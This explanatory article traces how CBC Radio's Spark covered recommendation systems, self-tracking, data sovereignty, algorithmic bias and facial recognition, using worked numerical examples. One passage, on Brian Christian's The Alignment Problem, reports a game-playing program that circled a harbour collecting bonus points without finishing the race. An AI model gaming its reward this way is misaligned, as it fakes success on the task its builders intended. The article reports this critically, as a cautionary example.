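# How CBC Radio's Spark covered algorithms, big data and machine learning before 2022

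## What was Spark, and how did it make its programmes?

Spark was a weekly radio programme about technology and society on CBC Radio One, the main English-language talk network of Canada's public broadcaster. Nora Young, a Toronto journalist, created it and hosted it from its first broadcast on 5 September 2007 until it ended in 2024. Young and her producers made it for a general audience and covered topics ranging from fan fiction and parents who track their teenagers' driving to software that chooses what people see, recognises their faces or takes over parts of their work.

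Producers Elizabeth Bowie, Tom Howell and Dan Misener launched the programme with Young. Michelle Parise, Adam Killick and Kent Hoffman made up a later team. Hugh McGuire (2007) copied the launch text into his blog post *Nora's Spark* two days before the first episode. The text described the programme as "a surprising and irreverent look at tech, trends, and fresh ideas". CBC broadcast each episode twice, on Wednesday mornings and Saturday afternoons, and also released it as a podcast.

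Reference works give Spark's length as 54 minutes, but *Podthoughts by Colin Marshall* (Marshall, 2009) put the early episodes at roughly 27 minutes. The programme may have grown longer within a year of that review, because in January 2010 Vermont Public Radio gave it a full hour on Saturday afternoons, becoming the first station in the United States to carry it (VPR, 2010). ABC Radio National broadcast it in Australia. Spark had reached 501 episodes by 26 February 2021.

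Spark was a magazine programme, with several short items around a loose theme. An archived copy of its blog, topped by Dan Misener's *Update on Cory Kidd and his weight loss social robot* (2007), gives the running order for 12 and 15 December 2007. The episode had a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, a television writer on the same subject, Daniel Gervais on the law of remixing, the film archivist Rick Prelinger, listeners confessing their love of old machines, a jazz funeral for a university mainframe, and advice on managing one's reputation online. With seven items in 27 minutes, each averaged less than four minutes, even before allowing for music, which left very little time to explain how a piece of software works. Marshall liked the programme but found it "slick, busy, snippet-y" compared with podcasts of the day, and thought it suited people who enjoy gadgets but don't want to hear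 about circuits.

The last new episode came out on 21 June 2024, according to TuneIn's *Spark*, a copy of the podcast feed. A summer series followed, ending on 30 August, and Young says the programme ended in September, after 17 seasons. Young stayed at CBC as a technology reporter and retired in August 2026.

### What Young thought technology journalism was for

Young took a master's degree in political science at McGill University. In 2012 she told Communitech, a technology organisation in Ontario's Waterloo Region, that she had studied technology "mostly from a political and philosophical point of view". From 1994 to 2002 she was the first host of Definitely Not the Opera, a CBC programme on pop culture. She began to write and broadcast about technological change there, according to the biography on Penguin Random House's *Nora Young*. She also made The Sniffer, a podcast on technology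 and trends, with Cathi Bond. Early in 2007 she pitched Spark to the CBC executives Jennifer McGuire and Chris Boyce, and made a pilot.

Young explained most fully what she wanted the programme to do in the Communitech interview, shortly before she published a book on self-tracking. She thought other journalists covered security and the technology business well and wrote good product reviews, but left out "how the technology is shaping the culture, and vice-versa". She put this down to editors sorting stories into business, lifestyle or front-page news, which left "a whole lot of life stuff that doesn't fit into those categories" unreported.

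Young also argued that people should discuss technology while it is new. Chairs and pens are technology too, she said, but nobody discusses them because a tool "just becomes invisible to us after we are so familiar with it". People work out the social rules for a new tool while it still feels strange to them, so a period of rapid change offers "a unique opportunity to really shape the tools, as they shape us". On this view, a programme about everyday technology serves a civic purpose by getting people talking before habits set. The argument assumes that users can see enough of a tool to have an opinion about it, which is true of a phone at the dinner table but much less obviously true of a ranking that a company computes out of sight.

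When the interviewer asked whether her view of technology was positive or sceptical, Young answered "Neither and both." She complained that technology journalism splits into enthusiasts and technophobes, so anyone who raises a question about how people use a device risks being taken for a Luddite. In 2012 she was optimistic mainly because she believed innovation had spread well beyond companies the size of IBM and Microsoft.

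She also admitted that the team sometimes missed what was happening in Canada because it chased very big trends, and she wanted to cover the Canadian technology scene better. She kept a Twitter list of past guests and always checked it for ideas, which may have narrowed the programme's coverage by leading her back to the same people.

### From a listener's comment to a broadcast

Spark's producers asked for the audience's comments before a broadcast, while most radio programmes of the time asked for them afterwards. Jasmyn Burke described the routine in *Lighting a Spark*, a March 2008 profile for the *Ryerson Review of Journalism*. A producer posted an idea and a question on the blog, such as whether readers had a funny story about helping a parent with a computer. After about a week, she collected and edited the comments, and Young drew on them in her interviews. The team then posted the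 finished interview on the blog for more comments and included some of these in the broadcast. Listeners could also leave phone messages, or propose topics and questions on a wiki, a website that its readers can edit. In February 2008 the team built an entire episode, "The Collaboration Show", from listeners' changes to a script it had posted online.

An item from the first season shows how the routine worked. In late November 2007 a listener, Craig Stowell, complained on the blog that his new laptop used about 50% more energy than the one he had bought two years before, and that programmes like Spark never mentioned this. On 4 December Bowie quoted him, sent him a reusable grocery bag and asked other readers whether a gadget's power use would stop them from buying it. Young repeated the question on air the following week. On 18 December Bowie published readers' tips for measuring electricity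 use at home. The next day's episode included an item by Tom Howell for Techiquette, the programme's etiquette column, on whether it is ethical to upgrade to electronics that use a lot of power.

The comment became a broadcast item in a little under a month. Stowell had wanted manufacturers to build devices that used less power than the previous year's, but judging from Misener's show notes, the item was about the buyer's conscience.

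Young told Burke that the method meant "relinquishing a bit of that know-it-all control aspect", since somebody in the audience might know more than the host. Burke questioned whether a self-selecting group of CBC listeners could ever be more popular than trained reporters. The producers still picked the comments, cut the tape and chose the guests, so they gave up less control than Young's remark suggests. Listeners contributed anecdotes, questions and occasionally a subject that nobody in the office had thought of.

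Early in 2010 the programme was also running the Spark Exchange, where listeners answered each other's technical questions. A staff member at VPR who trained roller derby skaters asked how to sort practice drills by skill, and twenty minutes later had the name of a note-taking service that could do it (VPR, 2010).

Interviews began with something a guest owned, made or did. In November 2007 Young interviewed Peter Rukavina about living with a Nabaztag, an internet-connected toy rabbit, and first asked him what it looked like. He was in a newsreader's booth in Charlottetown and she was in Toronto, connected by a telephone line that technicians in the two cities had booked. Rukavina later wrote in *Spark Up* that CBC put the unedited recording online the same day, a week before the planned broadcast, and that a shorter version went to air.

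Spark published both the full and broadcast versions of interviews for years. In *On Spark*, the blogger Anil Dash (2009) told readers that only part of his conversation with the programme would be on the radio. In Library Innovation Lab's *ShelfLife and LibraryCloud on CBC* (2011), a guest expected the broadcast to be "much shorter" than the interview already online. Editing could also add material. In Penmachine's *Edited "Spark" interview now available* (2008), a guest noted that the broadcast version included added readings from his blog and one of his own tunes as background music.

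An interview about explanation gives a good idea of how Young worked. She had been looking into how-to videos and came across Common Craft, which made them. According to the guest's own post, Common Craft's *Interview with Nora Young on CBC Radio's Spark*, they discussed what goes into a good explanation, why technology needs one, and why how-to videos were becoming so common. Young then asked the guest to explain podcasting on the spot. The conversation started from something listeners had probably watched, moved to a general question, and ended with a test listeners could judge. The post does not list what the guest considered the elements of a good explanation.

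### Four terms, and a drive in Sicily

Young told Communitech that on holiday in rural Sicily, she was using Google's maps to find her way among olive groves when she caught herself fuming that the service was slow. She was illustrating how quickly people take remarkable technology for granted. A navigation app is also a useful example for explaining this subject's vocabulary.

An *algorithm* is a set of steps a computer follows to turn input into a result, such as a ranking or a decision. Suppose a navigation app compares two roads to a village. One is 12 kilometres long with a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour, and the other is 9 kilometres long with a limit of 30. Following only steps that a programmer wrote, the app divides each distance by the speed limit, gets 12 minutes and 18 minutes, and recommends the longer road because it is quicker.

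The speeds are the weak point, because drivers on the first road may crawl behind tractors on market days or slow down in the rain, and no programmer could write a rule for every such case. *Machine learning* means making software by having it find patterns in examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Here the software would compare many past trips with the time each one took, and adjust its formula until its estimates came close to the real times. It could then estimate the time for a trip nobody has made yet.

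Those past trips are the *training data*, the examples a machine-learning system learns patterns from. Each might record the road, the day, the hour, the weather and how long the drive took. If nearly all of them come from Palermo, the estimate for a lane between olive trees may be badly wrong, even though nobody wrote a wrong rule.

*Big data* refers to very large collections of records, often by-products of everyday activity, that are analysed for patterns. Millions of phones reporting their positions while their owners drive to work would produce such a collection. The records become training data if someone uses them to build a machine-learning system, but they can also be useful without machine learning. For example, counting the phones on each road shows which one is busiest at eight in the morning.

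### What survives of the programme

When Marshall reviewed Spark in 2009, iTunes offered every episode, which he called "astonishing" for a public radio podcast. The later Apple Podcasts listing, *Spark*, has 12 episodes. Some individual segments remained available for years. *Weeks 4 & 5* (2023), a Thompson Rivers University course page, directs students to CBC's audio of a 2018 item on Canadians without internet access. For much of the rest, the evidence is written and varies in what it can prove.

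Only a recording fully proves what someone said. An unedited interview shows what a guest told Young, but only the broadcast version shows what radio listeners heard.

CBC's show notes are good evidence of who appeared and on what subject, but the team's announcements are less reliable. On 7 December 2007 Bowie wrote that the interview with Prelinger would air on 2 January, yet the show notes list Prelinger in the 12 December episode. Even a printed date can be misleading, because CBC replaced the Wednesday broadcast of the rabbit episode with a quiz show and aired the episode only on the Saturday.

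Other websites copied CBC's short texts, and these copies are often the only accessible trace of an episode. Slaw's *The Friday Fillip*, a column on a Canadian legal blog, reproduced part of an early running order. Digital Podcast's *Spark Plus from CBC Radio* lists the extended interviews that the team released separately. Its entry for Kelly McGonigal gives the title of her book on willpower and includes the claim that science can help people strengthen theirs. The entry identifies the guest, the subject and the rough direction of the conversation, but omits McGonigal's evidence and anything Young may have asked about it.

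In January 2014, Nora Young talked about her career and the creation of Spark on the podcast Broadcasting Canada (2014). The interview runs 65 minutes, according to Goodpods' *Nora Young* (2014). The published description mentions "still unanswered questions" about technology that intrigued her, but does not name any.

Guests' posts sometimes preserve details that CBC had no reason to publish. The show notes for the rabbit episode record only that Rukavina explained life with a Nabaztag. Young's opening question is in writing because Rukavina liked it enough to quote it in a comment on his own blog. But guests wrote these posts quickly and for friends, and the one on Moving Windmills (2007) gives the host's name as Nora York, directly above a passage from the CBC site that has the name right.

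## What did Spark tell listeners about recommendation systems and big data?

A *recommendation system* is software that predicts what a person will like or click on and chooses what to show them. Users rarely find out what it left out, so its mistakes are harder to notice than a navigation app's wrong arrival time. On Spark, the main critic of these systems was Ted Striphas, a communication scholar then at Indiana University.

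### Guessing one person's taste from other people's

Suppose four people rate films out of five, and Maya has not seen the thriller.

| | Heist film | Romantic comedy | Space documentary | Thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Omar | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Lise | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Paul | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The software first measures how far each person's taste is from Maya's by adding up the gaps between their ratings and hers on the three films she has rated. The total is 1 for Omar, 2 for Lise and 9 for Paul. It then gives each person a weight, so that people who agree with Maya count for more. One simple rule is to add 1 to the total gap and divide 1 by the result, which gives Omar 0.5, Lise 0.33 and Paul 0.1. To predict Maya's rating of the thriller, the software multiplies each person's rating by their weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights.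 The prediction is about 4.2, well above the plain average of 3.3. The software does the same for every film Maya hasn't seen and puts the highest predictions at the top of her screen.

The calculation uses no information about what happens in any of the films. It can also keep a film off Maya's list even if she would have loved it. If Paul gives a musical 5, Lise gives it 2 and Omar gives it 1, Maya's predicted rating is 1.8, so the musical will probably never appear on her list. The writer Eli Pariser described this kind of narrowing in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Real services have millions of users and also learn from what people click on or watch to the end.

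### "How do you argue with Google?"

Young spoke to Striphas for about fifteen minutes, most likely in early October 2011. Striphas wrote in *The Conversation of Culture*, a post on his blog The Late Age of Print, that the interview had taken place the week before. *Archive for Ted Striphas* lists that post between one from 26 September 2011 and one for Halloween. The interview also appears among items from the second half of 2012 in *Spark from CBC Radio*, Digital Podcast's copy of the programme's feed, so CBC may have released it twice. The episode description there calls Striphas "a little wary of algorithmic culture".

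Striphas used *algorithmic culture* to mean handing the sorting and ranking of culture over to computers. He became interested in the subject when he learned that Amazon's Kindle counted which passages its owners underlined and showed the popular ones to other readers. Shortly before the interview, he wrote on The Late Age of Print that people in the humanities had spoken for culture for about 150 years, but that engineers now increasingly decided what people came across, and the public almost never heard from them directly.

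Young asked Striphas, roughly, whether culture hadn't always been a black box, since publishers, professors and critics had never explained very clearly how a book became a classic. Striphas credited her with making him think harder about feedback, and answered her at length on the blog. He agreed that a small circle of white men had long made these decisions, but said that they argued with one another in public and that outsiders argued back. In his view, this is why English classes now teach Toni Morrison as well as Shakespeare.

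Recommendation systems also take in people's opinions, and Striphas distinguished two ways they do it. Latent feedback is what a company records in the background, as when Facebook notes that a logged-in user has visited another site with a "like" button. Direct feedback is what people knowingly provide, such as clicking "not interested" on an Amazon suggestion. Neither includes people's reasons, so Maya's 2 for the romantic comedy is the same whether she hated the script or saw the film on a bad date. He concluded that culture shrinks "from a series of arguments to a series of statements", while software weighs the opinions, as people used to do in front of each other.

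A reader, Chris M., objected under the post that markets have always worked like this. Chris M. argued that people who buy cinema tickets don't give reasons either, and that mass audiences were ignoring the gatekeepers long before Google. Striphas replied that popular works used to have much lower standing than the ones professors favoured, and that he was worried about what happens when companies build systems on the theory that social life organises itself. His reply doesn't really answer the point about tickets. He also offered no evidence that people argue about films less than they once did, and they can still do so over dinner. He is more convincing about accountability, because a critic who leaves out *King Lear* can be made to defend the choice. A listener used a similar example in MPMG Arts' *Ted Striphas & the Algorithmization of Culture* after hearing the interview. In 2016, Striphas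 was still asking how anyone could argue with Google, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Striphas discusses robot tastemakers marketplace podcast*.

He also told Spark's audience that people can manipulate rankings, and within weeks he had an example from his own blog, where hackers had planted links to dubious online pharmacies. The links were visible only to search engines and were meant to move the pharmacies up the search results. Only one of the 23 scanning services he tried had detected anything. Earlier that year, Striphas (2011) had written about two Amazon sellers whose software set the price of an out-of-print biology book based on the other's price. One kept its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, and the price eventually passed $23 million.

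Striphas used Google Maps, Facebook and Amazon's suggestions himself and didn't want to go back to the old elites. His remedy was "algorithmic literacies": people should learn to spot manipulation in a list of results, much as literature students learn to notice tone. Researchers could also run the same search in different countries and infer the company's choices from the differences. That seems a modest answer to the problem he described, since a reader who spots a bad ranking still has nobody to complain to.

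Young's question about the black box was also relevant to Ted Striphas's later work. His 2023 book looks for systems in human life before computers that resembled algorithms, according to New Books Network's *Ted Striphas, "Algorithmic Culture Before the Internet" (Columbia UP, 2023)*.

### Young's case for sharing data

Young's *The Virtual Self*, published in April 2012, is about *self-tracking*, recording data about one's own habits, movements, body or mood. The publisher's summary on NetGalley (*The Virtual Self*, 2012) separates what people choose to report from the data they leave behind without thinking about it, much like Striphas's distinction between direct and latent feedback. But Young was much more hopeful than Striphas about what people could do with the results.

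The legal scholar Ian Kerr set out Young's argument in a November 2012 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend new work. Young counted ordinary status updates as self-tracking and rejected the idea that people who post them are simply narcissists. She coined the term "auto-reportage" for "the continual registering of attitudes, tastes, and whereabouts". Her historical model was Benjamin Franklin, who listed the virtues he wanted to acquire, marked his lapses in a little book and hoped to see clean pages after thirteen weeks. She thought people like to see their days turned into numbers because a pattern suggests that life isn't random.

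Franklin kept the book himself, but a runner who records a route on a phone usually gives a copy to a company. Young knew this and wanted people to use the copies collectively. "Yes, our data is personal, but in another sense it's social," she says in a passage quoted by St. Benedict's Table, which organised a 2022 conference where she spoke. One person's movements are easier to understand alongside everyone else's. She called the combined picture the "Data Map".

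If 5,000 cyclists in a city pooled the routes recorded by their smartphones, for example, planners could see that hundreds of them detour around the same junction, a pattern no rider could find in a single record. The data would leave out cyclists without smartphones, though, and a planner who forgot about them might put a new bike lane in the wrong neighbourhood.

Young wanted her readers to become "data activists" who choose their tools carefully, question what those tools measure and volunteer data for public purposes. She asked why people should describe themselves by listing products they would like to buy. She also thought that citizens needed different kinds of contracts with online companies.

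Kerr called the book "meticulously crafted" but warned that its issues might not seem entirely new to specialists in internet law. He found its account of why people report on themselves fresh. Courts were increasingly treating people who shared information as having given up their right to expect privacy, and Young's account helped explain why that was wrong. However, Kerr was already an admirer of Spark, and he took the public benefits of pooled data largely on trust. Hansen's review for the *Literary Review of Canada*, *Digital and Disembodied*, placed the book in a debate between Clay Shirky, who thought the internet could put people's collaborative spirit to good use, and the much gloomier Jaron Lanier.

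The word "activist" is the weak point. People can pick a different running app, but it is much harder to avoid being tracked on sites that send data to Facebook. For that half of the problem, the book depends on its proposals about contracts and law, which individual readers can't carry out.

Spark's guests in the same year talked more about the companies. The writer Douglas Rushkoff told Young that people on Facebook and Google don't realise they are the content and that advertisers are the customers, according to Came of Age Before Computers' *Douglas Rushkoff, author of "Program Or Be Programmed"* (2012). In early 2012 Striphas similarly argued that Amazon valued the Kindle mainly as a way to learn about Kindle owners. Anil Dash said on the programme that terms of service were becoming intrusive and that users should push back. Dalton Caldwell's answer was App.net, a rival to Twitter that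 charged members $50 to join.

### Reading people's moods

In another 2012 item on data collection, Young asked Ian Cook, a human resources expert, about software that analyses what employees write in group chats and tracks their sentiment and emotion. Judging by the episode description on Digital Podcast, she asked what would happen if the company was reading messages that staff had written for each other.

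The simplest software of this kind scores words from a list. "Great" might count as plus one and "late" as minus one. The program adds up the scores for each message and averages them over a team or a week, so it would count the sarcastic "Great, another Monday meeting" as happy. A machine-learning version would learn from messages people had already labelled as happy or annoyed, and would catch more of the sarcasm. Both become less reliable once employees know about the software, because people can pretend to be cheerful in messages their manager might see.

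The artist Ben Grosser released a browser extension called Go Rando in 2017 to spoil such measurements. Facebook had added reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" to its "like" button the year before, so users had six to choose from and the company could record how each person responded to each post. Go Rando picks one of the six at random whenever the user clicks "like". In *Interview with CBC Radio About Go Rando*, Grosser says that he and Young discussed "emotional surveillance" on Facebook.

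The arithmetic supports Grosser's point. In 600 random clicks, each reaction should come up about 100 times, and usually between 82 and 118. A cheerful person and a furious one would end up with much the same profile, so the totals would reveal almost nothing about either of them.

Go Rando only works if its random clicks replace the sincere ones. Suppose someone has already made 600 sincere clicks, 420 of them "likes", and then makes 600 more with Go Rando. The total is about 520 "likes" out of 1,200. An analyst who guessed what had happened could subtract 100 from each reaction's total and recover something close to the original profile. Facebook would also still know which posts the person reacted to and when. In Striphas's terms, Go Rando ruins the direct feedback but not the latent feedback. It can also upset the user's friends, for example by putting an angry face on a birth announcement.

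### Whose data is it?

On 2 May 2021 Spark released "Democratizing Data". According to Neal's *M4*, on a University of British Columbia student blog, Young said about fifteen minutes in that people almost pay twice with their data, because they hand it over to use a platform and companies then use it to learn about their spending habits.

One guest was Jer Thorp, an artist who works with data. UBC Magazine's *Whose Data is it, Anyway?* describes how he had helped design software to arrange 2,983 names on the September 11 memorial in New York so that relatives, friends and colleagues would be next to each other. The project is a good example of using data with the people it concerns, because the software started from nearly 1,500 requests made by families.

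Thorp said on Spark that technology companies have a moral obligation to talk to the Indigenous communities whose data they take. According to Neal, Thorp compared data mining to colonial land grabs later in the episode. Nine seconds after that comparison, by Neal's timing, another guest, Branka Panic, described a trend in Canada and the United States towards giving "data sovereignty" back to Indigenous people.

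Data sovereignty means that a community decides who may collect information about it, where that information is kept and how it may be used. *S4-Episode 8*, from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, includes two sets of principles in its reading list. OCAP, a set of First Nations principles, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Both cover a gap in ordinary privacy rules, which mostly protect individuals. A company could remove every name from a set of health records and still publish something damaging about a small community without its consent.

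By 2021 the hope of 2012 had to some extent given way to questions of ownership and power. In 2019 Young gave a talk for *The Walrus*, a Canadian magazine, entitled "Why is technology making living worse?", which is a gloomier title than her book *The Virtual Self* would suggest. But Rushkoff and Dash were already talking about power in 2012, and Young called for new contracts in her book. The idea that data is social also survived. In 2012 she concluded from it that people should contribute to a shared map, while her guests in 2021 concluded that a community should be able to refuse. The evidence for 2021 is thin, since Neal was interested in Indigenous data and may have passed over more hopeful parts of the episode, whose title is not gloomy.

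### "Eerily predictive"

On 1 January 2023 Spark broadcast a retrospective of past interviews. In *CBC Interview as Part of Spark Retrospective*, Grosser says that he was in the opening segment and that the programme looked back at guests who had been "eerily predictive" about social media and algorithms. The programme also replayed interviews with the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, but Grosser doesn't say what they had predicted, or when.

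The description is generous to Grosser. Facebook was already collecting reactions when he made Go Rando, so he was criticising an existing practice. Striphas, too, was mostly describing what Google and Amazon did in 2011. Both were useful radio guests because they noticed these practices before many other people did, but they weren't forecasting.

An archive of more than 500 episodes can also contain a few good predictions even if the programme was not often right. A fair test would count the misses too, and Caldwell's interview would be hard to score. He explained on Spark how App.net might help outside developers who depended too heavily on Twitter. App.net closed in 2017, but in January 2023, a few weeks after the retrospective, Twitter blocked the independent apps that people used to read it, which was the kind of risk those developers faced.

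## How did Spark explain algorithmic bias and facial recognition?

*Algorithmic bias* means systematic errors or outcomes of an automated system that disadvantage some groups. Two Spark episode descriptions from 2016 mention it, both rather jokingly. The first lists "those pesky, biased algorithms" along with social media impostors and the changing smile in yearbook photos. The second mentions "algorithms, those weapons of math destruction" after a wetsuit inspired by beaver fur and 27 seasons of *The Simpsons*.

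Digital Podcast lists both episodes in order but without dates. The second comes five entries after an episode that looked back on the programme "10 seasons in". Spark's tenth season would have started in September 2016, so the second episode probably aired that October and the first a few months earlier.

*Weapons of Math Destruction* is the title of a book that Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance and advertising, published that September. She was giving many interviews at the time. She spoke at Harvard on 4 October, according to Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), and was on public radio in New York three days later. Young may have interviewed her too, but the description names no guests, so this is unconfirmed.

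### O'Neil's three marks of a harmful model

O'Neil's book gives three marks of a harmful model: opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if the people it evaluates can't see how it works or don't know it exists. It has scale if it affects a great many people, and it does damage if it deprives them of something important, such as a job or their freedom. O'Neil objected only to what the notes to the podcast interview *Cathy O'Neil on pernicious machine learning algorithms* call a "class of pernicious big data algorithms". A navigation app, for example, is opaque to most drivers and has enormous scale, but a wrong arrival time rarely does serious damage.

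One of O'Neil's examples is the public school system in Washington, D.C., which fired more than 200 teachers around 2010, some of them well respected, according to Firstpost's *Suggesting new Facebook friends to detecting skin cancers*. The schools rated some teachers partly with a formula that predicted each pupil's test result from earlier results and credited the teacher with the difference between the actual and predicted results. If the formula predicts a class average of 60 and the class gets 55, the teacher scores minus 5. But if last year's teacher secretly corrected the pupils' answers and the prediction should have been 52, this year's teacher scores minus 5 despite raising the class by 3 points. O'Neil describes a teacher, Sarah Wysocki, who suspected that something like this had happened to her and couldn't get a proper explanation of her score.

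This could happen without anyone disliking Wysocki. O'Neil's point, in Firstpost's article, is that "the person who builds the model defines success". In Washington, the builders defined success partly as a gain in test scores, which is easier to measure than good teaching.

Bias can also come from past data. The data journalist Meredith Broussard explained on a Prindle Institute podcast that a machine-learning system reproduces whatever patterns it finds in that data, including the results of past prejudice. O'Neil applied this to software that predicts where crimes will happen. Data & Society's announcement of one of her talks, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, warns of "pernicious feedback loops".

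In a hypothetical example of such a loop, two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and the police have ten patrols that each record five. Out of habit, the police send six patrols to the first neighbourhood and four to the second, so they record 30 offences in one and 20 in the other. Software that divides patrols in proportion to those records will keep the same split every month, even though the neighbourhoods have equal crime. If it instead sends eight patrols to whichever neighbourhood had more recorded crime, the police will next record 40 offences there and 10 in the other, which widens the false difference.

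O'Neil's three marks suit a radio audience because applying them requires no mathematics. They are less useful for settling an argument, since she doesn't say when a model becomes too opaque or too damaging. Opacity is also the hardest mark for an outsider to test. In The New Yorker Radio Hour's *It's Us Versus the Algorithms* (2016), she said she worried about people whose lives get worse without their ever learning why. Those people are unlikely to complain about an algorithm they've never heard of.

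### "Oh, algorithms"

Spark returned to the subject on 2 October 2020 with "Oh, algorithms". The episode description lists three guests, each with a different topic.

Sidney Fussell, who reported on technology for *Wired*, discussed surveillance and the misuse of data. A month earlier, he had written in the magazine about geofence warrants, which American police use to ask Google which phones were near a crime scene at a certain time. The owners had shared their location for other reasons, such as getting directions, and almost all of them had nothing to do with the crime. The software may work as its makers intended, but the problem is that police use the data for a purpose the phone owners never agreed to.

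Brian Christian, who writes about computing, explained that deleting race and gender from the data is not enough to make a system fair, because the remaining data may contain *proxy variables*, which stand in for what was left out. A postal code, for example, can stand in for race.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The lender deletes the column that records the group and approves everyone who lives in district 1, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live.

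| | District 1 (approved) | District 2 (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 |
| Group B | 100 | 400 |

The lender accepts 400 people from group A and 100 from group B without seeing which group anyone belongs to. Deleting the district as well might not help much, because a machine-learning system could find the same pattern in the applicants' schools or the shops they use.

The lender may have a business reason for the rule. If 90% of the people in district 1 would repay a loan and 80% of those in district 2, whichever group they belong to, then the rule correctly favours the district where people are more likely to repay. It still turns away 320 people from group B who would have repaid, compared with 80 from group A. Whether that is unfair depends on what one thinks a lender owes to people who are likely to repay but live in a district with a slightly lower repayment rate, and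 cleaning the data can't settle that question.

Christian also discusses in his book how deleting the column removes the record of group membership that people need to draw up the table and notice the problem. Deleting it can even add an error. Suppose that out of 100 men and 100 women with identical criminal records, 40 men and 20 women commit another crime. A system that uses each person's sex can estimate the risks as 40% and 20%, but a system without that column gives everyone 30%, which overstates the women's risk by half and might keep some of them in jail.

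Christian's book, *The Alignment Problem*, came out four days after the broadcast. The title refers to the difficulty of making an AI system do what people intend and value. Its early chapters cover social bias, but the book also covers AI safety, including researchers' fears about much more capable systems. In the introduction, Christian describes a program meant to learn to win a boat race in a video game. Its builders rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle a small harbour collecting bonuses without ever finishing the race. The builders made much the same mistake as the Washington schools, which rewarded a gain in test scores when they wanted good teaching.

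The episode description focuses on social bias in Christian's work and doesn't mention the boats or the more capable systems. That was a sensible choice for a general audience in 2020, when far more listeners had applied for a loan than had used an advanced AI system. Only the audio would show whether Young and Christian also talked about safety.

The third guest, computer scientist Rediet Abebe, talked about machine learning that widens opportunity. She co-founded Mechanism Design for Social Good, a network of researchers who apply algorithms to problems such as poverty and access to services. In a paper published earlier in 2020, she, Jon Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg studied how to distribute limited aid among families when a sudden expense could ruin some of them.

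Helping the poorest families first can miss those most at risk of a crisis. Suppose one family earns $2,000 a month and has $1,500 in savings, while another earns $2,600, spends all of it and has no savings. A $500 car repair would be unpleasant for the first family, but the second might lose its home. A rule based only on income would help the first family, while a system that estimated the risk of a crisis might choose the second. That system would need detailed records of people's savings and debts, which somebody could later use for another purpose. Fussell's more worried segment was about that danger, so it is more closely related to the hopeful guest's segment than it may seem.

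### How software matches a face

*Facial recognition* is software that identifies or verifies a person by comparing measurements of faces in images. Little record remains of what Spark broadcast about it before 2022. The closest match is a 2020 episode, "Tech, surveillance and racism", apparently number 480, which is described on the podcast site Podcatr. Ruha Benjamin, who wrote *Race After Technology*, told Young about the current climate of surveillance and about discriminatory design, which can reinforce racism while seeming neutral or even progressive. Richard Lachman of Ryerson University discussed Sidewalk Labs' cancelled plan for a heavily measured neighbourhood in Toronto, which he thought had exposed gaps in privacy law.

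The description doesn't mention faces, but Benjamin had talked about them elsewhere. In *Technology, Optimism, and Race Featuring Ruha Benjamin*, a 2019 episode of the podcast The Received Wisdom, she said that training facial recognition to tell Black faces apart might look like progress, but that the technology can become more harmful as it improves. Other CBC programmes dealt with the subject directly. In January 2020, the researcher Clare Garvie went on Front Burner, the network's daily news podcast, and backed calls to slow the technology down, according to CBC's *Putting the brakes on facial recognition technology* (2020). Spark covered facial recognition in CBC's *AI surveillance at the Olympics and on our borders* (2024), two weeks before its last new episode.

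A phone that unlocks for its owner verifies a face by comparing the person holding it with one stored record. Police who have a picture of a stranger need to identify a face, so their software compares it with a whole collection of records. In both cases, the software finds the face in the image and uses a network trained by deep learning to turn it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Engineers train the network on many photos of each person, adjusting it until two photos of one person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones.

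The software then calculates the distance between two lists and reports a match if that distance is below a limit. Suppose two photos of a woman are 0.4 apart, and a photo of her cousin is 0.7 from either of them. With a limit of 0.6, the software gets both comparisons right. A limit of 0.8 would also match the cousin, and a limit of 0.3 would miss the match between the woman's own photos. Whoever sets the limit has to choose which mistake to risk, and a false match can lead police to question an innocent person.

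The risk of a false match also grows with the size of the photo collection. The facial recognition tool that Toronto police bought searched about 1.5 million of the force's own mugshots, a reporter said on The Big Story, a Canadian news podcast. If the software wrongly matched one stranger in 100,000, a search of that collection would produce about 15 false matches, while a search of three billion photos would produce 30,000. Real systems show investigators only the closest candidates, but a close lookalike is much more likely to turn up among billions of faces than among a million.

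Error rates differ between groups partly because of the training data. In SuperDataScience's *Unmasking A.I. Injustice, with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini explained that collections of free photos have too many white men because they contain many politicians and other public figures. A network trained on few photos of Black women has little data for learning to tell them apart. It may produce very similar lists of numbers for two strangers, and a matching limit that works well for white men will then produce more false matches for Black women. Poor lighting and cameras that capture dark skin badly can make this worse.

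*Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (Stevens and Brandusescu, 2021), a study of facial recognition in Canada, cites error rates of up to 34.7% for women with darker skin and at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Those figures come from research by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on software that guesses whether a face is male or female. They are good evidence of lopsided training, but they don't mean that police software misidentifies Black women a third of the time.

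Stevens and Brandusescu also cite a finding that is closer to police work. A US government laboratory tested 189 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and East Asian people. Even a tenfold difference would turn the 15 false matches into 150. The gap varied widely, however, and was very small for some of the most accurate algorithms. The software is also less accurate on children than on adults, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Facial Recognition & Canadian Youth*.

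### Clearview AI in Canada

In 2020 Canadians had their own case to discuss, that of Clearview AI, a New York company that had copied billions of photos from websites and social media and let police search them for a face. More than 30 Canadian police departments used free trials of the software without telling the public. Stevens and Brandusescu report that the departments had run 3,400 searches from 150 accounts by the time the story broke. The RCMP, the federal police, also admitted using it. In March the digital rights advocate Nasma Ahmed discussed her call for a pause on facial recognition with the law professor Michael Geist on his podcast Law Bytes (2020).

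Stevens and Brandusescu trace the scandal to two gaps in the law. Canadian privacy law gave no special protection to biometric information, such as measurements of a face. The rules on public purchasing were also weak on transparency, and because an officer who signs up for a free trial buys nothing, there may be no contract to examine.

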